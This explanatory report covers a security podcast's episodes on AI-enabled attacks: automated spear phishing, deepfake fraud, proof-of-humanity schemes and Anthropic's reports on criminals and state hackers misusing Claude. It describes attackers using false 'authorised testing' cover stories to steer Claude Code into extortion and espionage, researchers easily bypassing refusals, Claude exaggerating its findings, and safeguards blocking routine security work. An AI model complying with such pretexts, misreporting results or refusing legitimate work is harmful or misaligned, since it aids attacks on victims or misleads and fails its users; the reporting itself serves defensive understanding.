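# Ashish Rajan's podcast on AI-enabled attacks: phishing, deepfakes and AI-assisted hacking

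## The podcast, its hosts and the record they left

On the *AI Security Podcast*, Ashish Rajan and Caleb Sima discuss artificial intelligence and computer security. Both are former chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for an organisation's security. The show began in October 2023 and had reached 63 episodes three years later. Most episodes are about how companies can use AI, keep it from leaking data and decide which products to buy. A smaller number are about criminals and state-backed hackers who use AI to write fraudulent messages, imitate voices and break into software. Rajan and Sima returned to these attackers every few months, usually to ask how much of the danger was real.

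Some terms recur throughout this report. Generative AI is AI that produces text, code, images, sound or video on request. A large language model (LLM), such as Claude or ChatGPT, is the kind that reads and writes text and code. Phishing is sending messages that trick people into giving up access or money. Spear phishing is phishing written for one chosen target, often after reconnaissance, which means gathering information about a target before an attack. A deepfake is AI-made audio, video or images that imitate a real person. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can abuse, and an exploit is the code or method that abuses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix when someone finds or uses it. Time to exploit is the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its first use in an attack. Penetration testing is an authorised attack in which testers try to find weaknesses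 in a company's systems. An AI agent is a model that can act through software tools as well as answer questions, and a hackbot is an agent that looks for vulnerabilities largely on its own. Scaffolding is the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, steps and checks.

### The hosts

Sima has spent his whole working life in security. In *The AI Episode* of the podcast Cloud Security Today, he told Matthew Chiodi that he ran away from home at 16, after his stepfather banned him from touching or reading about computers for a year, and never went back to school. At 24 he was chief technology officer of SPI Dynamics, a security company he had co-founded, which HP bought in 2007. The Org's *Caleb Sima* lists a second start-up, Bluebox, which the security firm Lookout acquired, and then a job as chief security officer at the trading company Robinhood. Before Robinhood he ran information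 security at Databricks, a data and machine-learning company, where he first became curious about how the models worked.

Sima left Robinhood in 2023 and studied AI from nine to four, as if it were a job. That same year Jim Reavis, the founder of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asked him to chair its AI Safety Initiative. Sima objected that he had been learning about AI for only three months, but accepted. His early opinions on AI therefore draw on two decades of experience with attackers but only a few months with LLMs.

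Rajan's background is in cloud computing, the renting of computing power and storage from companies such as Amazon. *Ashish Rajan*, his instructor profile at the training organisation SANS, lists him as head of security and compliance at PageUp People, and he teaches a SANS course on leading cloud security. By December 2022, when he was a guest on Cloud Ace's *Ashish Rajan* (2022), he was principal cloud security advocate for Snyk, which sells security tools to software developers. He also founded and presents Cloud Security Podcast, an older sister show to the AI podcast.

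### A launch, and a quiet first season

On 9 October 2023 the two men released a three-minute introduction, the *AI CyberSecurity Podcast Launch Trailer* (2023). They promised to apply cybersecurity to AI "without FUD", meaning fear, uncertainty and doubt, a term the security trade uses to criticise selling products through fear. They planned to release an episode every two weeks, each covering one AI theme and some news, and have come fairly close, at about one every two and a half weeks. The podcast has since changed its name. The show notes, meaning the published description and timed chapter list of each episode, still used *AI Cybersecurity Podcast* in October 2024, but by June 2025 they directed listeners to a website under the present name.

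The hosts left very little record of their view of attackers in 2023, because the AI CyberSecurity Podcast began with a trailer and a three-part primer, as its archive on the podcast service Castbox shows. The first part explained vocabulary, such as the difference between machine learning and artificial general intelligence (AI that reasons as broadly as an adult human). In the second, Rajan and Sima explained how an LLM works and what one costs to run. The third, which opened 2024, covered installing LLMs inside a company. Its chapter on "threats with LLMs" is part of a discussion of how to secure a firm's own systems. Chapters on what attackers might do with AI first appear a little later, in an early 2024 episode with the security writer Daniel Miessler.

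Rajan's other programme does not fill the gap. In spring 2023 he ran a three-part series on AI there, and one instalment, Cloud Security Podcast's *AI Security* (2023), released on 30 May, was about attacks on LLMs. In 14 minutes it covered the places where someone might interfere with an LLM application: user prompts, the data behind the application, the application itself and the machines it runs on. The episode description set the phishing email aside as something "everyone has been talking about", so AI-written phishing was already a common topic in Rajan's circle a little over four months before the new show began. The description does not indicate whether he thought the attention was justified.

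The podcast moves constantly between attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI, whose victims may own no AI at all. The best-known attack on AI systems is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. In *Caleb Sima of WhiteRabbit*, an undated interview, Snyder reports that Sima ranked prompt injection as the most likely and most damaging threat to AI systems, followed by data poisoning. That ranking has no bearing on whether criminals write better phishing messages with an LLM.

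### Sima on hype, and the comparison with the cloud

Sima bases his view of AI hype on a comparison with the arrival of cloud computing. His interview with Diana Kelley on Protect AI's *The MLSecOps Podcast* is titled *AI Beyond the Hype: Lessons from Cloud on Risk and Security*. The episode falls early in the show's third season, between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the RSA Conference, the security industry's big annual gathering in San Francisco. Its published description covers his career and security in building and using AI. His older conversation with Chiodi, *The AI Episode*, is a better source for the argument because it has a full transcript. It appeared on 21 October 2023, twelve days after the trailer for Rajan's podcast, so it also shows what Sima thought when the podcast began.

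When the cloud was new, he told Chiodi, companies wanted to know what it would do to jobs, how to make it safe and what to tell the board, and they were now asking the same questions about AI. He thought AI would probably prove much bigger than the cloud and was bound to change the world. But he was sceptical of particular fears and of the marketing, pointing out that vendors had used machine learning for years and were now calling it AI.

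Sima argued at greatest length against the fear of data leakage. CISOs were blocking ChatGPT because an employee might paste in something confidential, OpenAI might train a later model on it, and an outsider might then get that model to reveal it. Sima called this a low risk. He argued that an LLM predicts which word is likely to come next and does not store documents for retrieval, so extracting a particular social security number would be extremely hard. He also said staff were already giving away more through Google searches, the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and Slack channels. He described a mechanism but gave no measurements, and his argument addresses only how likely a leak is. Still, anyone who knows how a model works can check his reasoning, which is not true of most statements about AI risk from that autumn.

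He worried more about LLMs that companies would run on their own documents. A company chatbot might tell an engineer everyone's salary, which the engineer shouldn't see. A small collection of documents is also easier to corrupt than the whole internet. An employee could write a file insulting the chief executive 50,000 times, and the chatbot might repeat the insult as fact. The programme notes to a 2024 appearance, SC Media's *AI & Hype & Security (Oh My!) & Hacking AI Bias*, similarly describe much of AI security as old problems such as privacy, access control and identity.

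The cloud comparison works well for all this because it is all about adoption, but it works less well for attackers. A company that distrusted the cloud could put off the risk by staying out for a few years, but it can't put off a criminal's use of an LLM. Sima told Chiodi that he saw two "buckets", protecting AI and using AI to solve security problems, and that the second interested him more. Attackers' use of AI fits in neither, and the two men don't mention phishing or deepfakes in 42 minutes. Sima warned that the field was moving too fast for firm conclusions. He said a newcomer might do better to wait six months, since much of what they learned this week would be obsolete the next.

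### Money

Of the 50 episodes released between late February 2024 and the end of June 2026, 30 had guests, and many of those guests sell security products or services, which gives them a commercial interest in the subject. Edward Wu, who appeared in 2024 and 2026, runs Dropzone AI, which makes an AI security analyst. Ely Kahn came from SentinelOne, and the notes to his episode end with a pointer to the company's AI product. Adrian Ludwig discussed deepfakes and identity fraud as CISO of Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID, a scheme for proving that someone is human. In June 2026 the authorisation company Oso sponsored an episode whose guest was its own chief executive, Graham Neray.

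The hosts have commercial interests too. Sima has a venture fund, White Rabbit, and talked on the show in February 2026 about using AI to design its branding. Rajan's speaker biography at BSidesSF (2025), a San Francisco security conference, describes him as an early-stage investor. Guy Podjarny, the founder of Rajan's former employer Snyk, has been on twice, by then promoting a newer company. A 2024 episode on security frameworks included a framework from Databricks, Sima's former employer. Kelley, who interviewed Sima about the cloud, was CISO of Protect AI, the security vendor that presents her podcast. The October 2025 episode relies on a threat report by Anthropic, which sells the model the attackers used.

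Guests' commercial interests call for some care, though they do not always bias guests in the same direction. A start-up selling an AI defence benefits when attackers seem frightening, while a firm selling penetration testing by people has a reason to find hackbots disappointing. A guest who argues against his own product deserves more weight than one who argues for it, so it helps to know what a guest sells before hearing the argument.

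### What the show notes can prove

For most episodes, only the show notes are openly published. Pod Engine, a podcast search service that still lists the show as *AI CyberSecurity Podcast*, has transcripts for 57 of the 63 episodes, but only paying subscribers can read them in full.

Show notes are good evidence of when an episode came out, who was on it and what they talked about. Chapter times also give a rough measure of attention. In their report from the 2024 Black Hat conference, Rajan and Sima spent six minutes on deepfakes and a little over three on automated penetration testing. But chapter titles don't show what the speakers concluded, even when the title is a question, as with "Are Attackers Actually Using AI in the Wild?" (September 2025) and "Are AI-Driven Attacks Real?" (March 2026).

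The prose descriptions above the chapter lists go further, often attributing an opinion to Sima or a guest by name. Those attributions are usable as paraphrases. Claims without a named source are the programme's own publicity, which uses words such as "terrifying" and "internet-breaking". The notes also contain mistakes. MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, is short for Model Context Protocol. The notes had this right in April 2025, but gave it as "Multi-Cloud Platform" three weeks later and "Meta-Controller Protocol" in July. The automatic transcripts have a different kind of error, such as "Alt-Z" in Chiodi's for what must be "AuthZ", trade shorthand for authorisation.

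The episodes below deal most directly with attackers. Castbox gives no date for the first, but judging by its place in the archive, it came out between the start of 2024 and 23 February. The last comes from Pod Engine's listing, which does not name the guest.

| Date | Episode | Guest | Attack or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | What AI means for cybersecurity in 2024 | Daniel Miessler, Unsupervised Learning | Spear phishing, reconnaissance |
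| 4 Apr 2024 | The Evolution of Pentesting with AI | Rob Ragan, Bishop Fox | AI in penetration testing |
| 21 Aug 2024 | Our insights from Google's AI Misuse Report | Hosts only | Deepfakes, impersonation, fake content |
| 6 Sep 2024 | BlackHat USA 2024 highlights | Hosts only | Deepfakes, automated penetration testing |
| 22 Nov 2024 | AI Red Teaming in 2024 and Beyond | Miessler; Joseph Thacker, AppOmni | Prompt injection, AI-powered hacking |
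| 28 Feb 2025 | The Truth Behind AI Agents | Miessler | Agents in the hands of attackers and defenders |
| 20 Mar 2025 | The Future of Digital Identity | Adrian Ludwig, Tools for Humanity | Deepfakes, identity fraud |
| 5 Apr 2025 | How to Hack AI Applications | Thacker | Hackbots, flaws in AI applications |
| 6 Jun 2025 | AI in Cybersecurity | Phil Venables, formerly Google Cloud | Attackers' current uses of AI |
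| 9 Sep 2025 | The Future of AI Security is Scaffolding, Agents & The Browser | Jason Haddix, Arcanum; Miessler | Attackers' use of AI, autonomous hacking |
| 18 Oct 2025 | How Microsoft Uses AI for Threat Intelligence | Thomas Roccia, Microsoft | Malicious prompts, malware |
| 23 Oct 2025 | Anthropic's AI Threat Report | Hosts only | Extortion, sham IT workers, ransomware |
| 6 Nov 2025 | Inside the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge | Michael Brown, Trail of Bits | Finding and patching vulnerabilities, in a US defence research contest |
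| 19 Dec 2025 | AI Security 2025 Wrap | Hosts only | Prompt injection, the hosts' own forecasts |
| 18 Mar 2026 | Questions Every CISO Must Ask AI Security Vendors | Hosts only | AI-driven attacks, time to exploit |
| 18 Apr 2026 | Anthropic's Project Mythos | Hosts only | Zero-days, time to exploit |
| 21 May 2026 | Securing AI at the Speed of Engineering | Nick Reva, DoorDash; Shivani Doke | AI-written vulnerability reports |
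| 15 Sep 2026 | Black Hat 2026 | Not listed | Zero-days |

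## AI-written phishing and deepfake fraud

In an early 2024 episode of the AI CyberSecurity Podcast that ran more than 39 minutes, Daniel Miessler, Rajan and Sima spent two and a half minutes on spear phishing and another two on reconnaissance. The show notes contain no predictions from any of the three.

Spear phishing takes much more work than ordinary phishing, which sends everyone the same text. The attacker has to find out where the target works, who her colleagues are and what she is busy with, then write a message that fits. Attackers therefore have good reason to reserve it for people with access to a lot of money or secrets. An LLM with a search tool can do both the research and the writing, in many languages, at little cost. If it does them well enough, it becomes worthwhile to attack people who previously weren't worth the time.

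### A test on 101 people

At the end of 2024, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested software that automated spear phishing from start to finish, as described in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). It searched the web for a named person, compiled a profile of the person's work, interests and colleagues, wrote an email to match, sent it and recorded whether the recipient clicked the link. The software used OpenAI's GPT-4o for the research and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the emails.

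The researchers recruited the 101 participants through university flyers and mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers told them the truth only afterwards, a plan that a university ethics board had reviewed. They randomly assigned about 25 people to each of four groups.

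| Group | What each person received | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An ordinary spam email, toned down until mail programs accepted it | 12% |
| Human experts | One email for the whole group, offering a research collaboration | 54% |
| AI alone | A separate email for each person, based on an AI-written profile | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same, with a person stepping in where needed | 56% |

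The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and wrong for 4% of participants. The previous year's studies had found that AI needed human help to match experts, so this was quick progress.

The gap between the AI emails and the control email is too wide to be due to chance. The evidence that the AI emails matched those of human experts is much weaker. In a group of 25, each person accounts for four percentage points, and a click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 73%. The experts also wrote a single email for everyone in their group, while the software wrote a new one for each target. Heiding and colleagues therefore didn't test the AI against a skilled person who had studied each victim. That may not matter for most criminals, who wouldn't have studied their victims anyway.

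Click rates may well be lower outside the experiment. The participants were expecting emails from a project they had joined, and the details they had supplied helped the software find the right person even when the name was common. Clicking a link is also a smaller step than handing over a password or making a payment.

For comparison, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of simulated phishing campaigns, includes an experiment run without AI on 7,225 undergraduates. On average, 13.3% clicked, close to the 12% in the control group, but 37.3% clicked when the email threatened their course registration. The sender had picked something that nearly all the students would worry about, without researching them individually. Much of the benefit of tailoring a message seems to come from relevance, and a good guess can sometimes make the same email relevant to thousands of people. AI probably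 helps attackers most when their targets have no such worry in common.

Cost is the stronger reason for concern. Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the attacker has a large audience, because the main expense is building the software and each further target costs little. This is a calculation about incentives, and it assumes the attacker earns back the development cost. It doesn't require AI to write better than an expert. Individually written emails that work as well as a decent group email would be enough, if each one costs almost nothing.

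Safeguards in the models did little to raise that cost. In the experiment, the models never refused to research a person, and the researchers easily got round refusals to write the emails. It is hard to see how a model could have refused the research reliably, since a salesman preparing for a meeting makes much the same request as a fraudster. The last chapter of Miessler's episode is about whether models were becoming too restrictive. In a follow-up with him, according to the show notes, Sima challenged the direction of safety mechanisms and discussed how overregulation might hold back innovation.

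The same models can help defenders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms, and it did better when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked what its purpose was. However, the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly blocked 15% of legitimate emails, a rate no company would accept, would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms in a sample that small.

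These click rates come from 2024 models, which far more capable ones have since replaced. Attackers are also now using AI for both of Miessler's topics. Google (2026) reported in February that its threat analysts had seen attackers use AI over the previous few months to gather information and create highly realistic phishing scams. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) had already reported that attackers had moved beyond using AI merely to work faster. Using AI to write phishing emails more cheaply is a way of working faster, so by late 2025 Google's analysts were treating it as an older, more ordinary kind of misuse.

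Evidence that attackers use AI doesn't show how many more victims they catch, which is difficult to measure ethically. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) avoided sending AI-written emails to the people they were about and had volunteers judge emails instead. One group judged three AI-written spear-phishing emails, and another judged three real ones from a set of 35 in an industry database. Each group also judged two harmless emails. This design can show whether AI-written phishing emails look more or less suspicious than real ones, but it can't produce a click rate to compare with the 54% from 2024.

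### Two hundred reported cases

On 21 August 2024 Rajan and Sima turned from what AI might do to a study of how people had already misused it. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, examined about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and at two other parts of Google. They analysed the cases qualitatively, along with earlier academic work, to sort misuse by tactic and identify the motives and strategies behind it. They covered images, text, audio and video.

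The show notes focus on deepfakes, impersonation, fake content and the manipulation of public opinion. According to them, the people responsible often had minimal technical skill, so a company that prepares only for expert hackers will overlook a fraudster who subscribes to a voice-cloning service. The notes also raise the study's count slightly, from "approximately 200" to "over 200".

The hosts discussed the cases from a CISO's point of view. The chapter list suggests they spent ten minutes on attacks that compromise generative AI systems themselves, and it has no separate chapter on deepfakes. In the last part of the episode, Rajan and Sima compared human analysis of the report with analysis by ChatGPT and Claude. The notes don't record which lessons they thought a company should draw.

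Any such lesson would have to take into account that the sample includes only incidents that somebody noticed, recognised as involving AI and reported. A fake video of a politician is made to be seen, and journalists are keen to expose it. A well-written phishing email looks like any other email, the victim may never learn that a model wrote it, and an embarrassed company has good reason not to report it. A collection of reported incidents will therefore tend to overrepresent public fakes relative to private frauds. It is a good catalogue of what people do with generative AI, but a poor guide to how often they do each thing. A CISO who set a budget by counting the cases would probably spend too little on email.

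### From the video call to the help desk

The best-known deepfake fraud took place in early 2024, within the period of the DeepMind study. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. According to the Hong Kong police, the employee suspected phishing. The employee then joined a video call with convincing deepfakes of the finance chief and several colleagues, and sent the criminals about HK$200 million (US$25 million).

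The employee was right to doubt the email, but the call removed that doubt because it looked like independent confirmation, when in fact the criminals had arranged it. Staff training that ends with "if in doubt, speak to the person" fails in this situation unless the employee places the call, using a number the company already holds.

One fraud, however large, can't show how common such frauds are, but deepfakes were being discussed at Black Hat, the security conference held in Las Vegas that August. In the recap that Rajan and Sima released on 6 September, deepfakes got more time than any earlier topic except uses of AI in security. The show notes describe CISOs' rising concerns about AI platforms and list deepfakes as a separate theme. TechTarget's *Risk & Repeat* (2024) also describes a conference where most of the attention went to selling or protecting AI. Vendors advertised AI at their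 booths, a summit was devoted to it, and many talks covered threats to AI systems, such as prompt injection.

Phil Venables, formerly CISO of Google Cloud, appeared on the AI Security Podcast in June 2025. One chapter title from the episode still listed deepfakes among CISOs' worries, with a question mark, after data leakage and prompt injection.

By 2026 the typical corporate case had become simpler than Arup's. In *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter*, written for Google Cloud, McWalters (2026) describes attackers who copy an executive's voice from speeches, earnings calls and interviews. They call the company's IT help desk, claim to be locked out of an account shortly before an urgent deal, and try to get the login details. McWalters bases this on research by Google's threat analysts and casework by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Managers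 often judge help-desk staff by how quickly they finish calls, which gives staff a reason not to check carefully.

He recommends defenses that work even if nobody notices that a voice is fake. He wants companies to stop measuring speed on calls that involve someone's identity, and to replace text-message codes and phone prompts with physical security keys or with passkeys (login credentials tied to one device). This is good advice even if the threat is smaller than Google thinks, because a human impostor can also fool a hurried help desk.

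The figures McWalters cites are weaker than his advice. He cites a Mandiant finding that voice phishing featured in 23% of cloud-related security incidents. But voice phishing includes calls made in an ordinary human voice, so the share involving voice clones is at most 23% and could be far lower. He also puts losses at around $200 billion a year, growing by more than 20% annually, without naming a source or explaining which crimes the total covers. That would equal 8,000 Arup frauds every year. The total may cover online deception as a whole, but it shouldn't be treated as an estimate of losses from deepfakes.

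### Proving that one is human

If people can't reliably spot a fake, another approach is to let genuine people prove that they are genuine. Adrian Ludwig, who had led Android security at Google and been chief trust officer at the software company Atlassian, discussed this on the show on 20 March 2025. AI Security Podcast's *The Future of Digital Identity* (2025) ran for 57 minutes, including 15 on how AI had affected identity, nearly 18 on authentication and about two on what people could do today.

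World ID, the scheme Ludwig's employer helps to build, starts with a device called the Orb, which interviewer Jon Bateman described on a Carnegie Endowment podcast as about the size of a soccer ball. The Orb scans a person's eyes. The scan can establish that a living human is present and, because iris patterns differ from person to person, that this human hasn't signed up before. The second check stops one fraudster from registering a thousand times. The person then holds a digital credential and can show a website that its user is a verified human, without giving a name.

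According to the show notes, Ludwig and the hosts debated whether people should trust governments, companies or decentralised systems with their identity. A government can tie a credential to a legal identity, but it can also use the credential to track people, and it leaves out anyone without papers. A company may move faster, but it can change its terms or lock a customer out. A decentralised system makes tracking harder because no single body holds all the records, but someone still has to build it and persuade people to trust it. World ID is closer to the decentralised option because it uses a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep. But its users also have to trust the Orb, the eye-scanning machine that a private company developed.

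Ludwig had a stake in the outcome of that debate. In Pulse 2.0's *Tools For Humanity*, he says his job is to contribute to the security strategy of World, the wider project, which aims to become the world's largest identity and financial network. By the time of a16z crypto's *AI vs. ID*, where the hosts present the technology as private by default, he was chief architect as well as CISO. Sam Altman, who co-founded Tools for Humanity, also runs OpenAI, whose products make it easier to imitate people.

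Alex Blania, another co-founder of World, says in Bankless' *Can Worldcoin Fix The Internet's 99% Bot Problem?* (2025) that the company will adopt any other proof of humanity that works. But he says only the Orb can reach enormous numbers of people and keep working as AI grows more powerful.

The main objection concerns privacy. In Bateman and Pickles (2026), Bateman asked the chief policy officer of Tools for Humanity whether bots would force people to prove their identities online, giving up privacy and eroding democracy. World's supporters reply that the check is anonymous. Ian Dilick, who works for the foundation behind World, says in Web3 with Sam Kamani's *Proving You're Human in the Age of AI* that users need no passport scan or email address and leave no data on a server outside their control. If that is accurate, it answers much of the worry about leaks and tracking, but not the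 worry about force, because once enough websites demand a credential, anyone who refuses the scan loses access to them.

Proof of humanity is also an incomplete defense against corporate fraud. It can hold back swarms of fake accounts, but it would not by itself have saved Arup, because the criminals behind the call were human and could have proved it. Arup's employee needed to know whether the finance chief was really on the line. Employers also need to verify applicants' identities to screen out North Korean IT workers who apply for remote jobs under false names.

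The podcast has since covered phishing and deepfakes less. The five episodes of the AI Security Podcast released between 28 October and 4 December 2026 are about AI agents, the tools that control them and the attacks they can carry out, and none has a chapter on either kind of fraud.

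## What attackers were found doing with AI in 2025

On 23 October 2025, Rajan and Sima spent 52 minutes discussing ten cases in which criminals and state-backed hackers had misused Claude, or tried to. The cases came from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August. Most of the attackers wanted AI for technical work, such as breaking into networks, writing malware (malicious software) or holding down a programming job.

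### Extortion, sham employees and ransomware

The first case was an extortion campaign that potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can write programs and run commands on a computer. The attacker gave it a file of standing instructions that included a cover story about authorised security testing.

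Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access points for weak ones, helped the attacker collect passwords and move through the victims' networks, and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It also sorted the stolen records. The attacker threatened to publish the data instead of locking the victims' files. Claude analysed each victim's finances to work out how much to demand, then wrote a ransom note with details of that victim's money, staff and legal exposure. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid.

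Anthropic calls this "vibe hacking", from "vibe coding", which means describing the software you want and letting AI write it, sometimes without reading the code. The *AI Security Podcast* show notes call it "biohacking", which is probably a mishearing, since nothing biological was involved.

The second case was about North Korea's sham IT workers, who used Claude to invent careers, tailor applications, prepare for interviews and pass coding tests for remote jobs at Western technology companies. Once hired, they used it to do the work. Anthropic classed 61% of their activity as building the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% as general programming, 10% as interview preparation and 3% as server-side programming. Anthropic does not say how many workers or employers were involved. It cites an FBI assessment that these schemes earn North Korea hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but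 that figure includes income that doesn't depend on AI.

Anthropic concluded that the workers couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally without Claude. In its reconstructed examples, one worker asks what a smiley means and another about a colleague's message on the first picnic of the season. The conclusion is plausible, but Anthropic could see only the workers' requests, not what they could have done without Claude. Most of the requests would have looked normal coming from an honest employee. The hosts spent three and a half minutes on checking applicants' identities, a problem related to the one World ID tries to solve.

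In the third case, a seller based in Britain used Claude to build ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Claude supplied the encryption and ways to get past security software and stop victims from restoring their files. The seller had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, a kit with a control panel cost $800, and a tool for hiding other programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller couldn't have built the difficult parts alone. The case shows that someone with little skill could make saleable ransomware, but Anthropic gives no number of buyers or victims, so it's unclear how much damage the ransomware did.

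The hosts covered the other seven cases more quickly. A Chinese group used Claude for nine months in attacks on Vietnamese telecoms companies, government databases and agricultural systems. A Russian-speaking developer used Claude to write malware, and samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, within two hours. Anthropic's automatic checks stopped a group of North Korean hackers before they entered any prompts. The remaining four cases involved fraud: profiling people from stolen browser data, reselling stolen payment cards, creating false identities and running romance scams. The romance-scam service had more than 10,000 monthly users and advertised Claude as its emotionally intelligent model.

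### Old attacks, made easier

According to the show notes, the discussion presented AI as making existing attacks easier to carry out and more professional, but not necessarily creating new kinds. The volume of these attacks might still be low, but their potential impact was significant. The notes don't attribute this view to either host.

The cases support the first part well, since extortion, job fraud and ransomware are all older than LLMs. "Lowering the bar" is less clear, because it can mean letting an unskilled person do something new or saving a skilled person work. The ransomware seller is an example of the first. The Russian-speaking developer, whose case got the episode's longest chapter, is closer to the second. This developer understood the inner workings of Windows well and relied on Claude to write the code, although Anthropic filed the case under "no-code malware". Nobody can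 tell from these ten cases whether volume is low, because Anthropic picked them for their interest.

Phil Venables discussed attackers' real uses of AI, as opposed to the hype, in the podcast's 6 June episode. The episode notes don't include his answer, but he gave one to Clint Gibler of the security newsletter tl;dr sec in an interview from the same conference week, published on 17 June. Venables thought people were exaggerating attackers' advanced uses of AI. He said most attackers were getting basic productivity gains, such as better phishing emails and deepfakes, and weren't finding new vulnerabilities or new ways to combine them. He recommended login methods that phishing can't defeat and better business controls.

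That was a reasonable reading of the public evidence, but it was soon out of date. Anthropic identified the vibe-hacking campaign that same June. The vendor Alice's website summarises an undated interview in which Venables's main concern is attackers using AI to work at greater scale.

Jason Haddix and Daniel Miessler also discussed whether attackers were using AI in the wild, in a 9 September episode that covered the DARPA contest for automated bug-finding as well. They and the hosts spent nearly seven minutes on that question and another three and a half on the "script kiddie", an unskilled attacker who runs other people's tools. The notes include no answer on either subject. Their description of the episode is mostly about attacks on companies' own AI systems, including using an LLM to reach the developers and applications connected to it.

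Rajan and Sima also complained in October that companies were slow to use AI for defence. They spent almost a quarter of the episode on this, ending with the gap between "security for AI" and "AI for security", two categories Sima had described to Chiodi in 2023. The notes don't include their explanation for the slow uptake. One likely reason is that a company can't let an unreliable agent lock out its staff or shut down a server, while a criminal loses little when an attack fails.

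Some companies, however, were using AI for defence. In their December review of the year, the hosts ranked automating the security operations centre, the team that handles alerts, as AI's biggest practical success in security. In an April 2026 episode, Heather Ceylan, CISO of the file-sharing company Box, described a system that handled 38% of first-line alerts automatically.

### The prompt as a clue

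In the episode of 18 October, Thomas Roccia, a security researcher at Microsoft, suggested a way to look for this kind of misuse. Investigators already share "indicators of compromise", traces such as the address of an attacker's server, so that others can search their own systems for them. Roccia proposed an "indicator of prompt compromise", arguing that when someone uses generative AI for malicious purposes, the prompt itself counts as evidence. His open-source tool, NOVA, searches prompts for suspicious patterns.

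The extortionist's instruction file, with its false cover story and list of methods, would have provided many such patterns. Few people can see a file like that. The AI provider can, and so can a company that logs the use of its own AI systems, though privacy law prevents such logging in some regions, a problem raised in Haddix and Miessler's episode. If a criminal runs a model on a private computer, nobody else sees the prompts. Outsiders can't learn much from Anthropic's August report either, because the prompts printed in it are simulations.

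Another difficulty is that honest security testers ask for many of the same things as attackers. The hosts discussed this problem for nearly five minutes. It was still unresolved in June 2026, when the law firm Mishcon de Reya reported in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that safeguards on Anthropic's newer Fable model were blocking routine work by legitimate security professionals.

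Roccia's projects show that defenders benefit from the lower skill requirement too. He built an AI agent to trace the laundering of money from a $1.4 billion cryptocurrency theft. He also described how AI was making reverse engineering (figuring out what a program does without its source code) accessible to people who had never specialised in it.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

Weeks after the hosts called the volume of attacks low, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) disclosed a much more automated operation. Anthropic had detected it in mid-September, more than a month before their episode came out. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The campaign targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic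 confirmed a handful of break-ins.

A human operator chose a target. Software the group had built then divided the attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude Code. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms running defensive tests. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote and tested exploits, collected logins and sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. People approved the main decisions, such as whether to begin an attack or which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

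Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, whereas a person had directed operations throughout the vibe-hacking campaign. But Claude often exaggerated its findings, reporting logins that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI, but that humans had done the hardest part, which was building the software around Claude. The article's opening line, that the group breached at least 30 organisations, confuses targets with successful breaches.

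The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise and that existing defences could already detect the techniques. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without these indicators, other organisations couldn't check whether the same group had attacked them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for the disclosure but wanted to know which tasks AI had actually sped up and how often people had intervened. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs.

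Beaumont was right that the techniques were ordinary. GTG-1002 relied mostly on freely available penetration-testing tools, so the hosts' conclusion that AI hadn't created new kinds of attack still held. But that conclusion leaves out the labour AI saves. A shortage of skilled people limits how many targets a group can attack at once, and that limit matters less if one operator can do the work of ten. The campaign is weaker evidence that AI lets novices attack, because building the system required experts.

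### A year of banned accounts

In June 2026 three Anthropic researchers published a broader study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to compare against ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the research organisation MITRE. That gave them 13,873 observations.

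The attackers mostly used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69% used it to develop attack tools, nearly always malware, while only 6.5% used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The balance shifted somewhat between the first and second halves of the year.

| Measure | Change from first to second half |
|---|---|
| Accounts rated medium risk or higher | From 33% to 56% |
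| Developing attack tools | Down 12% |
| Phishing | Down 8.6% |
| Finding user accounts inside a network | Up 8.9% |
| Automated removal of stolen data | Up 6.2% |

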